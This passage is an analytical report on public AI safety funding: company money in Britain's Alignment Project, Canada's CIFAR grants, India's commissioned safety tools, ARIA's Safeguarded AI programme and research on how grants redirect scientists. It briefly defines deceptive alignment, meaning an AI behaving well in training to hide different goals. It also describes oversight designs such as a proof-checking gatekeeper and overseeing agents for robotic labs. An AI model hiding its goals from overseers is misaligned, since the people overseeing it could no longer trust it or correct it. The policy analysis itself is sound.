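Midtraining was also an unreliable way to teach rules that the later examples didn't cover. The team left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. Midtraining raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%.

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better versions of the technique than the team could reconstruct from public information. A made-up shipping company is also very different from a real product. But the work is useful for a public fund to support, because a company has less reason to publish evidence against a method it relies on. The team also had money from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, so the Alignment Project doesn't deserve all the credit.

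### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI says that its gift neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one. The dates support this, since the panel was due to finish its work in November 2025 and AISI announced the gift the following February. Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the fund's backers, is helping to administer the money.

The rules would have allowed more influence than OpenAI describes. Under the AI Security Institute's guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Funders can have innocent reasons for using their own criteria, since an investor has to judge whether a start-up could make money. But the rule also applied to Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which backed the fund from the beginning. It is not publicly known whether either scored any proposals.

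There is still a good case for taking company money. AI companies create many of the risks and will use many of the solutions, so it is fair that they help pay. At £450,000 a project, OpenAI's gift pays for about 12 projects that taxpayers would otherwise have had to fund or do without. A professor who takes a grant directly from OpenAI has a reason to please the company if she wants another. She has much less reason to worry about OpenAI's opinion if the money passes through a fund with 16 backers, some of them rivals, and a panel that none of them controls. Refusing company money would not make the fund neutral either, because AISI belongs to a department that promotes AI.

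The case against taking OpenAI's money is also strong. AISI tests OpenAI's models before their release, and it now depends on OpenAI for about a fifth of its largest grant fund. Even without threats from OpenAI, officials who hope for a second gift have a reason not to fund, say, a project that audits OpenAI's safety claims, and outsiders wouldn't hear about a project that AISI quietly turned down.

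Company money may also affect which questions researchers ask. In medicine, which has much more experience of this than AI, reviews have found that company sponsorship tends to draw research towards products that companies can sell. Most of that evidence concerns companies that dealt with researchers more directly than OpenAI does here, so the danger may be smaller in this case.

OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that independent teams should explore conceptual, theoretical and speculative ideas. This division is sensible, but it would leave few independent researchers examining the companies' products. AISI's agenda also has a strong theoretical side, though AISI published it before OpenAI joined.

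The fund is probably better with the companies' money than without it. The research published so far shows no sign of company influence, and one project casts doubt on a technique that companies might have hoped would work. But AISI shouldn't leave outsiders to guess whether backers influence the research. It could publish which backer paid for each project and whether any backer scored the proposal, and use only public money for research on a backer's own products.

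### The missing second round

In February 2026 AISI promised that applications for the next round would open that summer, and it repeated this to researchers in March. By August it thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, but it gave no reason for the change.

The simplest explanation is that the money had run out. If AISI had awarded the whole £27 million in the first round, a second would have needed new contributions. Staff time could be another reason, since monthly calls between research sponsors and 60 teams would mean 60 calls a month. AISI may also have decided that another kind of grant would work better. It directs researchers to its grants page for other programmes, but in May that page listed nothing new. The page marked the systemic grants as closed and still invited applications to the Challenge Fund, which had stopped taking them the previous August.

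The delay affects new applicants and also the 41 teams AISI shortlisted that were not among the first 60 winners. Each of these teams could spend several weeks improving its proposal with a specialist, and much of that effort is being wasted unless the late gifts paid for some of their projects. AISI could fund the best of them without a new call for proposals, although some of the researchers will have moved on to other work.

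There may soon be money for more projects. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. The package mainly addresses cyber-attacks, biological threats and other dangers from advanced AI, and the article doesn't mention grants or the period the money covers. A tenth of the £120 million would pay for about 27 more projects of average size.

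## Canada's grants through CIFAR: from established AI chairs to the social sciences

Canada paid its share of the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research charity that is not part of the government. CIFAR also runs its own AI safety grant programme with money from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is part of the government.

The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The institute is an office inside that department and has two research streams. In one, the National Research Council, a federal agency, works with partners on projects that the government chooses, such as detecting deepfakes. In the other, CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose. CIFAR (2024) put its share of the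 budget at C$27 million (roughly £15 million), more than half of the total.

CIFAR was an obvious choice because it had helped run Canada's national AI strategy since 2017. The centrepiece of that strategy is the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, which helps universities pay for AI professors and their laboratories. By May 2026 the programme had 143 chair holders, according to CIFAR (2026), each attached to one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. So when CIFAR started funding AI safety, it already supported many of the likely applicants.

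### Leaving the choice to an outside body

AISI itself made the final choice of winners for the British systemic grants. In Canada, a research council of scientists and managers advises CIFAR, which planned to have the council and outside experts assess the second round of proposals. A minister who disliked a project would probably find it harder to block quietly in Canada than in Britain.

Running the programme through an existing organisation also made it less vulnerable to politics. In January 2025 the prime minister suspended Parliament, which ended the government's main AI bill. CIFAR opened its first call that same month. In May, Evan Solomon took the new post of AI minister and began urging companies to adopt AI quickly, as BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported. CIFAR announced the winners in June. Britain's systemic grants, by contrast,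 opened only after an election.

CIFAR's independence is limited because the government pays for the programme and CIFAR agreed to support priorities that the Canadian AI Safety Institute identified. The programme's two directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, made some choices of their own. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that they would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes and breaches of privacy, rather than possible human extinction. They also excluded research on AI's energy use.

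The bigger weakness is that CIFAR is so close to the researchers it funds. Its website has listed 11 council members, including the two directors. Five held AI chairs, three worked for the national AI institutes and one worked for CIFAR. The other two came from the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia, and the one from the university became a chair holder in May 2026.

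One council member, University of Toronto professor Sheila McIlraith, also won a grant in the first round, for a project on setting rules for AI agents. CIFAR didn't mention her seat on the council in its announcement of the award. AISI similarly left out Yoshua Bengio's advisory role when it funded LawZero. Conflicts like this are hard to avoid in a small field. McIlraith's project may well have deserved the money, and CIFAR presumably kept her out of the decision.

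The government may also learn less from the projects than it would by running the programme itself. British research sponsors follow their projects closely and work alongside the people who test new models. Canadian teams report to CIFAR and present their findings to the council, where the National Research Council has one seat.

### What C$100,000 buys

CIFAR has made three kinds of award. Catalyst Projects are seed grants, and Solution Networks are larger collaborations that last two or three years. The third kind pays for Canadian projects in the Alignment Project.

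Most of this money pays for people. The University of Toronto's *Call for Proposals* for a fellowship in AI and science offers each postdoctoral researcher C$85,000 a year in salary and C$11,000 in benefits. At that rate, C$100,000 pays for one researcher for a year and leaves C$4,000 for travel, software and other expenses. The last row of the table applies the same rate to the other awards.

| | Catalyst, 2025 | Catalyst, 2026 | Solution Networks | Alignment Project |
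|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Money per project | C$100,000 | Up to C$140,000 | C$700,000 | C$165,000 |
| Length | One year | Up to two years | Two or three years | One year, perhaps two |
| Postdoctoral time it could buy | 1 year | Nearly 1½ years | A little over 7 years | About 1¾ years |

Each of the 2025 grants would support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). At Toronto's rate, two people would use up the grant in about six months. The fellowship may pay better than most such jobs, but a team with two researchers would probably still need other funding. A professor with an AI chair usually has some, because the chair helps to pay for postdoctoral researchers.

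In the second round, CIFAR offered less money per year but for longer, up to C$70,000 a year for two years. That doesn't quite cover a full-time researcher at Toronto's rate, but it suits a professor who wants to support a doctoral student and run a survey. A two-year project also gives a newcomer more time to learn the subject.

The Solution Networks are closer to the larger grants that AISI's systemic programme never delivered. One network works on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence and the other on AI systems that handle some dialects badly, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. CIFAR required teams in the synthetic content stream to include at least one member from the social sciences, humanities or law and at least one with technical expertise in AI, according to a notice from Memorial University. AISI had only encouraged such teams.

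Canada pledged C$1 million to the Alignment Project. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the four Canadian projects would each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, so the rest of the pledge would fund only two of them for a second year.

By the end of March 2026, more than a quarter of the way through the institute's first five years, CIFAR had announced awards worth a little over C$4 million, about 15% of its C$27 million. CIFAR has other costs, such as meetings and staff, but it seems to have plenty left for grants.

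### Did the second round reach new people?

All ten of the first Catalyst projects included at least one AI chair holder. Of the 16 researchers Brooks named, 11 held chairs, and six projects had a chair holder as their only named leader. For the second round, Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, identifies chair holders in only two of the eight projects and lists them second in both.

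Much of this apparent broadening probably comes from the rules. CIFAR's second call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), required the main principal investigator to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities, which few AI chair holders had. The principal investigators also had to be on the faculty of a Canadian university, but they didn't need to hold a chair.

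It is less clear whether first-round applicants needed a chair. University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants* shows that CIFAR's older Catalyst scheme, for AI research in general, required at least one applicant on each proposal to hold one. If CIFAR kept that condition for the safety grants, ten out of ten was inevitable. But it didn't copy all the older rules, because those also required at least two principal investigators from different institutions, and most of the safety projects had only one investigator. Without a chair requirement, ten out of ten would suggest that CIFAR's reviewers strongly preferred people it already funded, or that few others applied. Applicants had only four weeks to write a proposal, which favoured researchers who followed CIFAR's announcements.

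The Alignment Project's Canadian projects suggest that the second Catalyst round had fewer chair holders because CIFAR had changed the subject and the rules on who could lead. AISI didn't require applicants to hold a Canadian chair, yet three of the four Canadian project leaders do. The fourth, Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, wants to use simulated data from high-energy physics to study how AI models learn. Four projects are too few to prove much, however, and chair holders may simply be the strongest candidates for technical work.

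CIFAR did make other changes that would help newcomers. Applicants' research records counted for only 15% of the score. Potential benefit to society counted for 35%, originality and significance for 25%, feasibility for 15%, and the mix of disciplines for 10%. CIFAR also offered to introduce social scientists to computer scientists. This inexpensive service is useful because a sociologist who has never worked on AI may not know whom to ask.

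Researchers who are new to AI safety can still bring old projects to it. Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto won a grant to study how a chatbot's displays of empathy affect patients' trust and medical decisions. That is a worthwhile question, but the project's title includes the phrase "deceptive alignment", which alignment researchers normally use for an AI system that behaves well in training to hide different goals. Inzlicht uses it for artificial sympathy that wins too much trust, which does not require hidden goals. This may be an innocent difference between disciplines or a mild case of relabelling existing work as AI safety.

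In the second round, a computer scientist without an AI chair could join a team but not lead one, and the first round had no project led only by such researchers. CIFAR could reach them with a technical call that reserves some grants for applicants it has never funded. That would also reduce the risk, common among funders, of giving new money mainly to past winners. For example, Zhijing Jin, a chair holder at Toronto, won a share of a second-round Catalyst grant a month after CIFAR announced her Alignment Project award.

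### Three projects

Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina lead CIPHER, a first-round project to detect foreign interference in domestic politics. Their system combines the judgement of human experts with AI that can analyse several kinds of material, such as text and images. They plan to give the tool to civil society groups around the world.

The human experts are essential because foreign campaigns are rare compared with ordinary political argument. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 posts belong to a campaign, and the software catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the other posts. It would flag nearly 1,100 posts, and only one in 12 would belong to a campaign. Without a careful check, an activist group could accuse hundreds of real citizens of working for a foreign power. A one-year grant can pay for a prototype, but the groups that use it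 will need someone to keep it up to date as the campaigns change.

Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chair holder at the University of Toronto, proposed a safety system for self-driving laboratories, in which AI and robots carry out chemistry experiments with little human help. The system has three parts:

- a physical "black box", like the one on an aircraft, which would help investigators work out what went wrong after an accident
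- several AI agents that oversee safety
- a "digital twin", a computer model of the laboratory that tracks the conditions inside it

For example, if a robot were about to heat a mixture that gives off a toxic gas, the overseeing agents might stop it, and the digital twin might show that the ventilation had failed. Like Carl Macrae's AISI-funded project, the black box draws on air crash investigation. Airlines carry flight recorders because regulators require them, but Aspuru-Guzik will have to persuade other laboratories to adopt his design.

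It is also unclear whether this work needed a safety grant. The University of Toronto hosts the Acceleration Consortium, a large group that develops self-driving laboratories with federal money, and anyone who builds such a laboratory has to prevent fires anyway. The best argument for the grant is that Aspuru-Guzik wants to set safety benchmarks that other laboratories could use. A team concerned only with its own equipment would have little reason to do that.

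The third project, from the second round, is on AI governance by Indigenous communities. Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia is working with Jacob Taylor of First Nations University, Robin Billy of the Secwepemc Nation and Ethan Clark of Nationsfirst Technologies. They want communities to oversee how organisations use AI and data that affect the communities, and they will test this model of oversight in a "living lab".

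The team draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries without handing them to the state or a private owner. It also draws on the Great Law of Peace, the traditional constitution of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of Indigenous nations in eastern North America. The Secwepemc live in British Columbia, on the other side of the continent, so the team will have to work out how much of the Haudenosaunee tradition suits them.

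The team calls AI safety a "common-pool resource", Ostrom's term for something that people can use up and can't easily be kept from using. The term doesn't obviously fit, because protecting one community from a faulty AI system doesn't leave less protection for another. It fits a community's trust better, because one careless project can use up that trust at the expense of everyone who comes later.

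A competition among AI professors would be unlikely to produce this sort of project. But CIFAR requires every principal investigator to have a university post, so a First Nation can't lead a project about how to govern itself. AISI, by contrast, let charities and public bodies lead its systemic projects.

### Early results and the missing postdocs

CIFAR's review of its first year came out in January 2026. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) summarised it as C$2.4 million, 12 projects and more than 55 experts. These figures measure what went into the programme, which is understandable because the Catalyst teams had received their awards only seven months earlier.

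Davidson also highlighted CIPHER, which is still in development, along with a Vector Institute study of how reliable and accurate 11 leading AI models are and a "studio" at Mila that works on protecting vulnerable people who use companion chatbots. The study and the studio sound useful, but neither is among the ten Catalyst projects or the two Solution Networks, so they aren't evidence that the grants worked.

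The postdoctoral researchers may be the more important result, since CIFAR promised that they would form a community of young AI safety specialists. Its announcement of the first grants didn't name any of them. Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, names one, James Benoit, among the leaders of Catalyst projects in the review. The grants were due to end around mid-2026, and it is unclear how many of these researchers still work on AI safety.

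The timing of CIFAR's calls didn't help them. Most of the first-round leaders were computer scientists, so they couldn't lead a proposal in the second round. The Alignment Project stopped taking applications in September 2025, three months after CIFAR announced the Catalyst grants and too early for the teams to have many results. Of the 16 researchers named in the first round, only Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto appears among the leaders of CIFAR's later safety awards. He co-directs the Solution Network on courts, for which CIFAR had begun inviting applications before it announced his first grant. (LawZero's money from the Alignment Project is for work close to Bengio's own Catalyst project.)

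Funding established professors helps here. A chair holder can often use other money to keep a good researcher for another year, while a sociologist with one small grant may have to let the person go. But if the professor could have paid the researcher all along, the grant added less. CIFAR could find out which happened by asking each team who paid the researcher before and after the grant, and what job the person took next. It already requires final reports from the second-round teams, so this would add little work.

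In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and about 70 more AI chairs, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). The institute's money is for technical research, testing models and monitoring new risks, and it is unclear how much CIFAR will be able to give out as grants. A second year for all ten of the first Catalyst projects would cost C$1 million, or 2% of the new money.

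## Two other public models: India's commissioned projects and ARIA's programme directors

Most of the funders described so far invite researchers to propose their own projects and then ask experts to judge the proposals. India's government first decides which safety tools it wants, then looks for institutions to build them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also backs the Alignment Project, appoints one person to design a research programme and choose teams to carry it out.

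### India's list of tools

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (roughly £900 million) over five years. Its "Safe & Trusted AI" part gets ₹20.46 crore (under £2 million), according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). That is 0.2% of the total, and computing power gets more than 220 times as much.

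Shortly before the Mission began, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the first call for proposals, the *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*. It offered to fund ten projects and listed ten themes, including auditing tools, ways of explaining an AI system's decisions, and "machine unlearning", which means removing from a trained model something it should not have learned. DARPA also sets the topics for AI Forge in advance, but it lists problems to solve, whereas MeitY mostly listed kinds of product. Applicants could bid for several themes if they ranked them. MeitY warned that it might not consider proposals on other subjects.

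For the second call, IndiaAI, the government division that runs the Mission, cut the list to five themes, including deepfake detection and watermarks for AI-generated content. Inc42, an Indian business news site, reported 2,000 proposals in the first round. The figures for the second round come from the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

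| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 22 December 2023 | 10 December 2024 |
| Closed | 4 February 2024 | 9 February 2025 |
| Winners announced | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Themes | 10 | 5 |
| Proposals | 2,000 | More than 400 |
| Projects chosen | 8 | 5 |
| Success rate | 0.4% | About 1% |

Britain's systemic grants funded about one proposal in 15, compared with one in 250 in India's first round. MeitY called the Indian applications "expressions of interest", but they could run to 20 pages, longer than NSF's full proposals.

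The themes were less binding than they looked. In the first round, two of the ten themes had no project of their own. In the second, three of the five winners work on deepfakes and none on watermarks. The government classified the other two under "bias mitigation" and "penetration testing", which were not on the published list. The selection committee seems to have preferred funding good proposals to funding a complete set of tools. That was sensible, but researchers who took the list literally may not have applied.

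### What the winners get and what they have delivered

A winning team gets a grant for a project lasting up to two years. The official announcements don't give individual amounts, but if the whole safety budget went to the 13 projects, the average would be about ₹1.6 crore (less than £150,000). The real average may be lower, because the budget also pays for guidelines and other work.

The grant does not buy computers, so applicants need their own. They may be able to get cheaper computing from another part of the Mission. MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a minister's written answer to parliament, gives an average price of ₹115 an hour for an AI chip. The government would pay up to 40% of that for eligible users, who could then pay as little as ₹69, which is less than a pound.

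The same answer lists the first eight projects. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur on bias in health care systems. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation. In the second round, a company and a public institute in Dharwad won funding for Anvil, which will test generative AI for security weaknesses.

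It is much harder to say what the teams have finished. In July 2026 the technology minister told parliament that the government had selected 13 projects (Business Standard, *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission*), which is just the total from the two rounds. Later that month, ETV Bharat's *Govt Strengthens Rules To Curb AI Deepfakes* (2026) described all 13 as deepfake detection projects, though only three are. Neither article mentions anyone using a finished tool.

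The first-round projects should reach their two-year limit around the end of 2026 or soon after, when there may be more to report. Outlook Business' *Govt, academia developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing* reports that IndiaAI's chief said the tools are meant to let anyone building an AI application test it for problems. If that is the aim, the government should count the developers who use them.

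The safety projects may also be receiving their money slowly. According to the news article *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*, a parliamentary committee found that MeitY had spent only 32% of one year's revised allocation for the Mission, and that the Mission's budget for 2026–27 was half the previous year's. These figures cover the whole Mission, so the small safety projects may not have been cut.

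### What changes when the funder chooses the product

MeitY's experts looked mainly at each institution's capability and track record, which makes sense for a government ordering a tool. University projects needed an existing laboratory and a leader with a regular faculty post and experience in responsible AI. Start-ups had to be at least two years old and other companies at least five. These rules excluded most young researchers from leading a project, and a statistician new to AI would have struggled to qualify.

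The rules did let companies apply, which NSF had not allowed, along with private colleges that taught AI and had official approval. MeitY also gave credit for collaboration, and several teams include a likely user of the results. Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service, for example, is a partner in AI Vishleshak, which aims to detect faked video and audio and forged signatures. A forensic laboratory can tell the researchers what evidence a court would accept, and could start using the tool as soon as it works.

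The disadvantage is that the funder learns less about which problems it should worry about. A ministry that orders a detector for faked voices will know after two years whether the detector works, but not whether faked voices were the most important problem. AISI's systemic grants were meant to answer that kind of question.

One Indian project comes closer to exploration. Digital Futures Lab and Karya are studying gender bias in language models used for farming. For example, a chatbot that treats every farmer as a man might give a woman advice that omits a loan she could get. The team plans to build a public benchmark of this bias, and the results should show the government how serious the problem is.

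IndiaAI could also learn a lot from its three deepfake teams by testing all their detectors on the same recordings, including fakes made with software newer than the detectors. Detectors often do well on the kinds of fakes they trained on but badly on new kinds, a problem the AI Vishleshak team wants to solve.

### ARIA and the gatekeeper

ARIA is modelled on DARPA, whose programme managers run their own programmes for a limited time. Peter Highnam of DARPA told British MPs that its staff move fast because their badges have an expiry date, according to a transcript on Parallel Parliament (2021).

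ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began as the plan of David Dalrymple, a software engineer and mathematician known as "davidad". In *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), he shared NSF's view that good results on ordinary tests give little assurance of safety. He wanted guarantees closer to those engineers give for a bridge.

His solution was a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only after proving that the risk is acceptable. For an AI that controls part of an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

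1. Engineers, with help from AI, build a mathematical model of the grid and the conditions it might face.
2. They define harm and decide how much risk to accept.
3. An AI searches for a proof that the controller stays within that limit in all of those conditions.
4. A simple program checks the proof, and the engineers switch the controller on only if the proof is correct.

Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is much easier. Nobody therefore has to trust the AI that found it. One of Dalrymple's examples of a safety limit can be written as

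P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

A blackout that would have happened anyway would not count against the AI. However, the proof applies only to the model of the grid, so if the engineers forgot to include flooding, the guarantee would not cover a flood.

### How a director turns a plan into projects

Dalrymple divided the work into parts that depended on each other, and ARIA invited separate bids for each. The table includes the cybersecurity projects that ARIA added in 2026.

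| Part | What ARIA wanted | Teams | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, safety limits and proofs | 22 | Over £1 million for three Oxford projects |
| Software | Tools for storing models, checking proofs and working with people | 3 to 6 expected | £14.2 million |
| Society | Ways to decide which risks are acceptable and who controls the tools | 6 | – |
| Early applications | Studies of possible uses, such as drug supply chains | 9 | – |
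| Specialised AI | Models trained to use the tools | 1 planned, then cancelled | £18 million planned |
| Cybersecurity | Important software and hardware with proofs of security | 8 | £22 million |

The theory awards were small by ARIA's standards. The three at Oxford averaged a little over £330,000, judging by the total in the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six software teams, or about £2.4 million to £4.7 million each.

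ARIA asked the theorists to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the new languages, rather than 22 separate sets of papers. Dalrymple expected them to change problems every few months, or even every month, if a better one came up. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work.

This arrangement makes the teams meet, which encourages the cooperation that AISI hoped to get from its systemic grants. The risk is that a close group can cite and extend each other's work for years without producing anything outsiders need. Dalrymple partly addressed this by bringing the applications forward after public feedback, so that potential users of the tools could influence the theory.

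The director's taste shows in the choice of projects. At least nine of the 22 theory projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* have titles that use terms from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. A panel seeking a balanced set of projects would probably not have chosen so many. If category theory turns out to be the right foundation, ARIA will have supported it on a scale that few other funders would have considered, but otherwise much of the theory money will have gone to the wrong approach.

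### The change of direction

ARIA changed its plan sharply in late 2025. It had intended to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to train specialised AI models, and had already offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled that shortly before the final deadline, he told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the teams. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

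The reason was that AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He thought that ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do much of the work the £18 million was meant to pay for, so ARIA moved the money into the tools that those models would use. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives a second reason. Dalrymple had hoped that governments and companies would agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, but an early agreement had become less likely. The programme would now concentrate on making society harder to damage.

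ARIA also cancelled a planned second call for applications in physical systems, though the existing projects could finish. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The new priority is cybersecurity, partly because AI is making attacks easier. The eight new teams will use AI to help prove that important software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call, teams would work in eight-week sprints while a separate team tried to break what they built.

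An earlier DARPA programme set a precedent for this by producing mathematically verified software that withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even in a helicopter. The method never spread widely because writing the proofs by hand took so much work, but AI could change that. Kathleen Fisher, who led the DARPA programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Cancelling the £18 million award looks like the right decision. Ammann cites a test in which a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, rebuilt scientific software that would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. A new non-profit would have struggled to keep up with such models. But the cancelled project was also meant to test one of Dalrymple's central claims, that an AI system with a proven safety limit could outperform one without it. The programme ends in 2027 and may never test that claim properly. Success in cybersecurity would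 be valuable, but grid operators would still not know whether to trust an AI controller.

### Which model works better?

India chose its products in advance but still took about eight months after each deadline to announce winners. AISI took about five months to announce the Alignment Project's winners, despite receiving twice as many applications as India did in its second round. ARIA is the quickest to change course. It stopped an £18 million competition after a couple of conversations, which would be almost impossible for a funder that had already signed 60 separate agreements, but the sudden decision hurt teams that were preparing bids.

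The minister responsible for India's projects has to answer questions in parliament, and one answer listed all the first-round winners. But parliament has learned much more about which projects the government chose than about how well they work.

ARIA has more freedom. The government exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had its first chance in this parliament to question the agency in September 2025 (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). Amin and Wichers found in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that about 13% of the £400 million ARIA had allocated in two years went to American companies or their new British offices. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams in the UK, and that its contracts with foreign organisations bring benefits back to Britain. The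 criticism concerns the agency as a whole, and the companies named in the article were mostly working on subjects other than AI safety.

ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, has a conflict of interest that is more relevant to AI safety, because he kept his post while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Onwurah, the MP who chairs the science committee, has asked the government what checks it made beforehand and how it will protect commercially valuable information. Anthropic could benefit from early knowledge of what ARIA's teams are doing, even though the programme's tools will eventually be open source.

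Highnam told MPs that DARPA works fast while obeying a number of laws and under constant oversight. His evidence weakens the argument, made by ARIA's defenders, that secrecy and light rules let the agency act quickly. ARIA has, however, published the original plan for Safeguarded AI, the revised plan and its reasons for the change. AISI has published far less about its Challenge Fund.

An Indian team must spend its grant on the project that IndiaAI approved and return whatever it doesn't need. That protects public money, but a team that discovers a better problem halfway through has little reason to say so. ARIA's theorists were free to switch to another problem. However, a director who can change a programme's goals can also avoid failing by changing them, so ARIA should judge Safeguarded AI against the 2024 plan as well as the 2026 one.

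ARIA has been more welcoming to unusual applicants. Independent researchers lead two of the theory projects, and small organisations outside universities lead four. ARIA also funded teams from economics, law and philosophy, and it runs a website where people can find partners for cybersecurity bids. But newcomers have to fit the director's plan, so a sociologist with a good idea about AI in hospitals would have had a better chance with AISI, and an Indian engineer with a working deepfake detector would have done best with IndiaAI.

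The main objection to India's approach is that officials can order only the tools they have already thought of. The government replies that India needs tools suited to its own languages and social conditions, which foreign funders are unlikely to pay for. This argument is convincing for a project on bias in farming advice, but less so for machine unlearning, which researchers elsewhere also study. IndiaAI could keep its list and still reserve one or two grants in each round for problems that applicants identify.

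ARIA's approach depends heavily on one person's judgement. The usual defence is that committees tend to avoid strange ideas, and that an agency with several directors can tolerate some of them being wrong. This argument works for ARIA as a whole but is less reassuring for AI safety, where the whole £59 million depended on a single director's plan.

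## Can a grant change what a scientist works on?

Governments wanted these programmes to bring new researchers into AI safety as well as to produce results. The programmes are too young to show whether grants can attract new researchers, but economists have studied the question in medicine, energy and other sciences.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction. NIH lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls. It sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each call, which covers a fairly narrow topic such as brain tumours in children (Myers, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, 2019).

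### The price of a new direction

Myers paired the calls with about 140,000 scientists who could have answered them, making just over 20 million pairs. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application.

He then measured how close each call was to the scientist's earlier publications, using a method that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. The similarity between two documents *a* and *b* is

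Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*a*) × *w*ⱼ(*b*), with *w*ⱼ(*x*) = λⱼ(*x*) / √*f*ⱼ,

where *f*ⱼ is how common topic *j* is in the literature as a whole, and λⱼ(*x*) is larger if document *x* mentions the topic more often. Two documents therefore score highly if they both dwell on the same rare topics. Other things being equal, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score.

A call's similarity to a scientist's past work affected whether they applied much more than the money on offer did. In one version of the model, Myers found that a call one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by 17.5 in 10,000. Increasing the money available by one standard deviation raised it by 4.1 in 10,000, enough to offset less than a quarter of a standard deviation of distance from past work. Applications came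 mainly from scientists whose work matched the call very closely. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes about four times as much expected funding. An early abstract of the study, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. A change of one standard deviation is small. In one of Myers's examples, a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys could easily go on to test a dengue vaccine on monkeys. She would need four times the funding to be equally willing to work on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimated that for a 30% change of direction, which is common in the data, a scientist would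 need to expect about $4 million, more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

These figures may be too high. Myers inferred the costs from who applied, so he couldn't distinguish scientists who never noticed a call from those who refused to change topics. NIH staff also told him that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have left some of those gaps because the topics were unattractive. Targeted calls may still be good value, because they seem to have drawn more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

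### What £200,000 could change

AISI's systemic grants and its Challenge Fund each award at most £200,000, or about $270,000. That is a fifteenth of Myers's $4 million and about a seventh of the average NIH grant in his data. His estimates also concern expected money, which is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. A team with a one-in-15 chance of winning £200,000, as in the systemic competition, has an expected award of about £13,000.

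An award of this size is therefore unlikely to move an established scientist who is happy working on a distant topic. It will mostly attract people whose work is already close, as NSF's programme attracted control engineers, and people who already wanted to move but lacked the money. There could still be enough people in the second group, because Myers's figures are averages and a small programme needs only a few dozen recipients.

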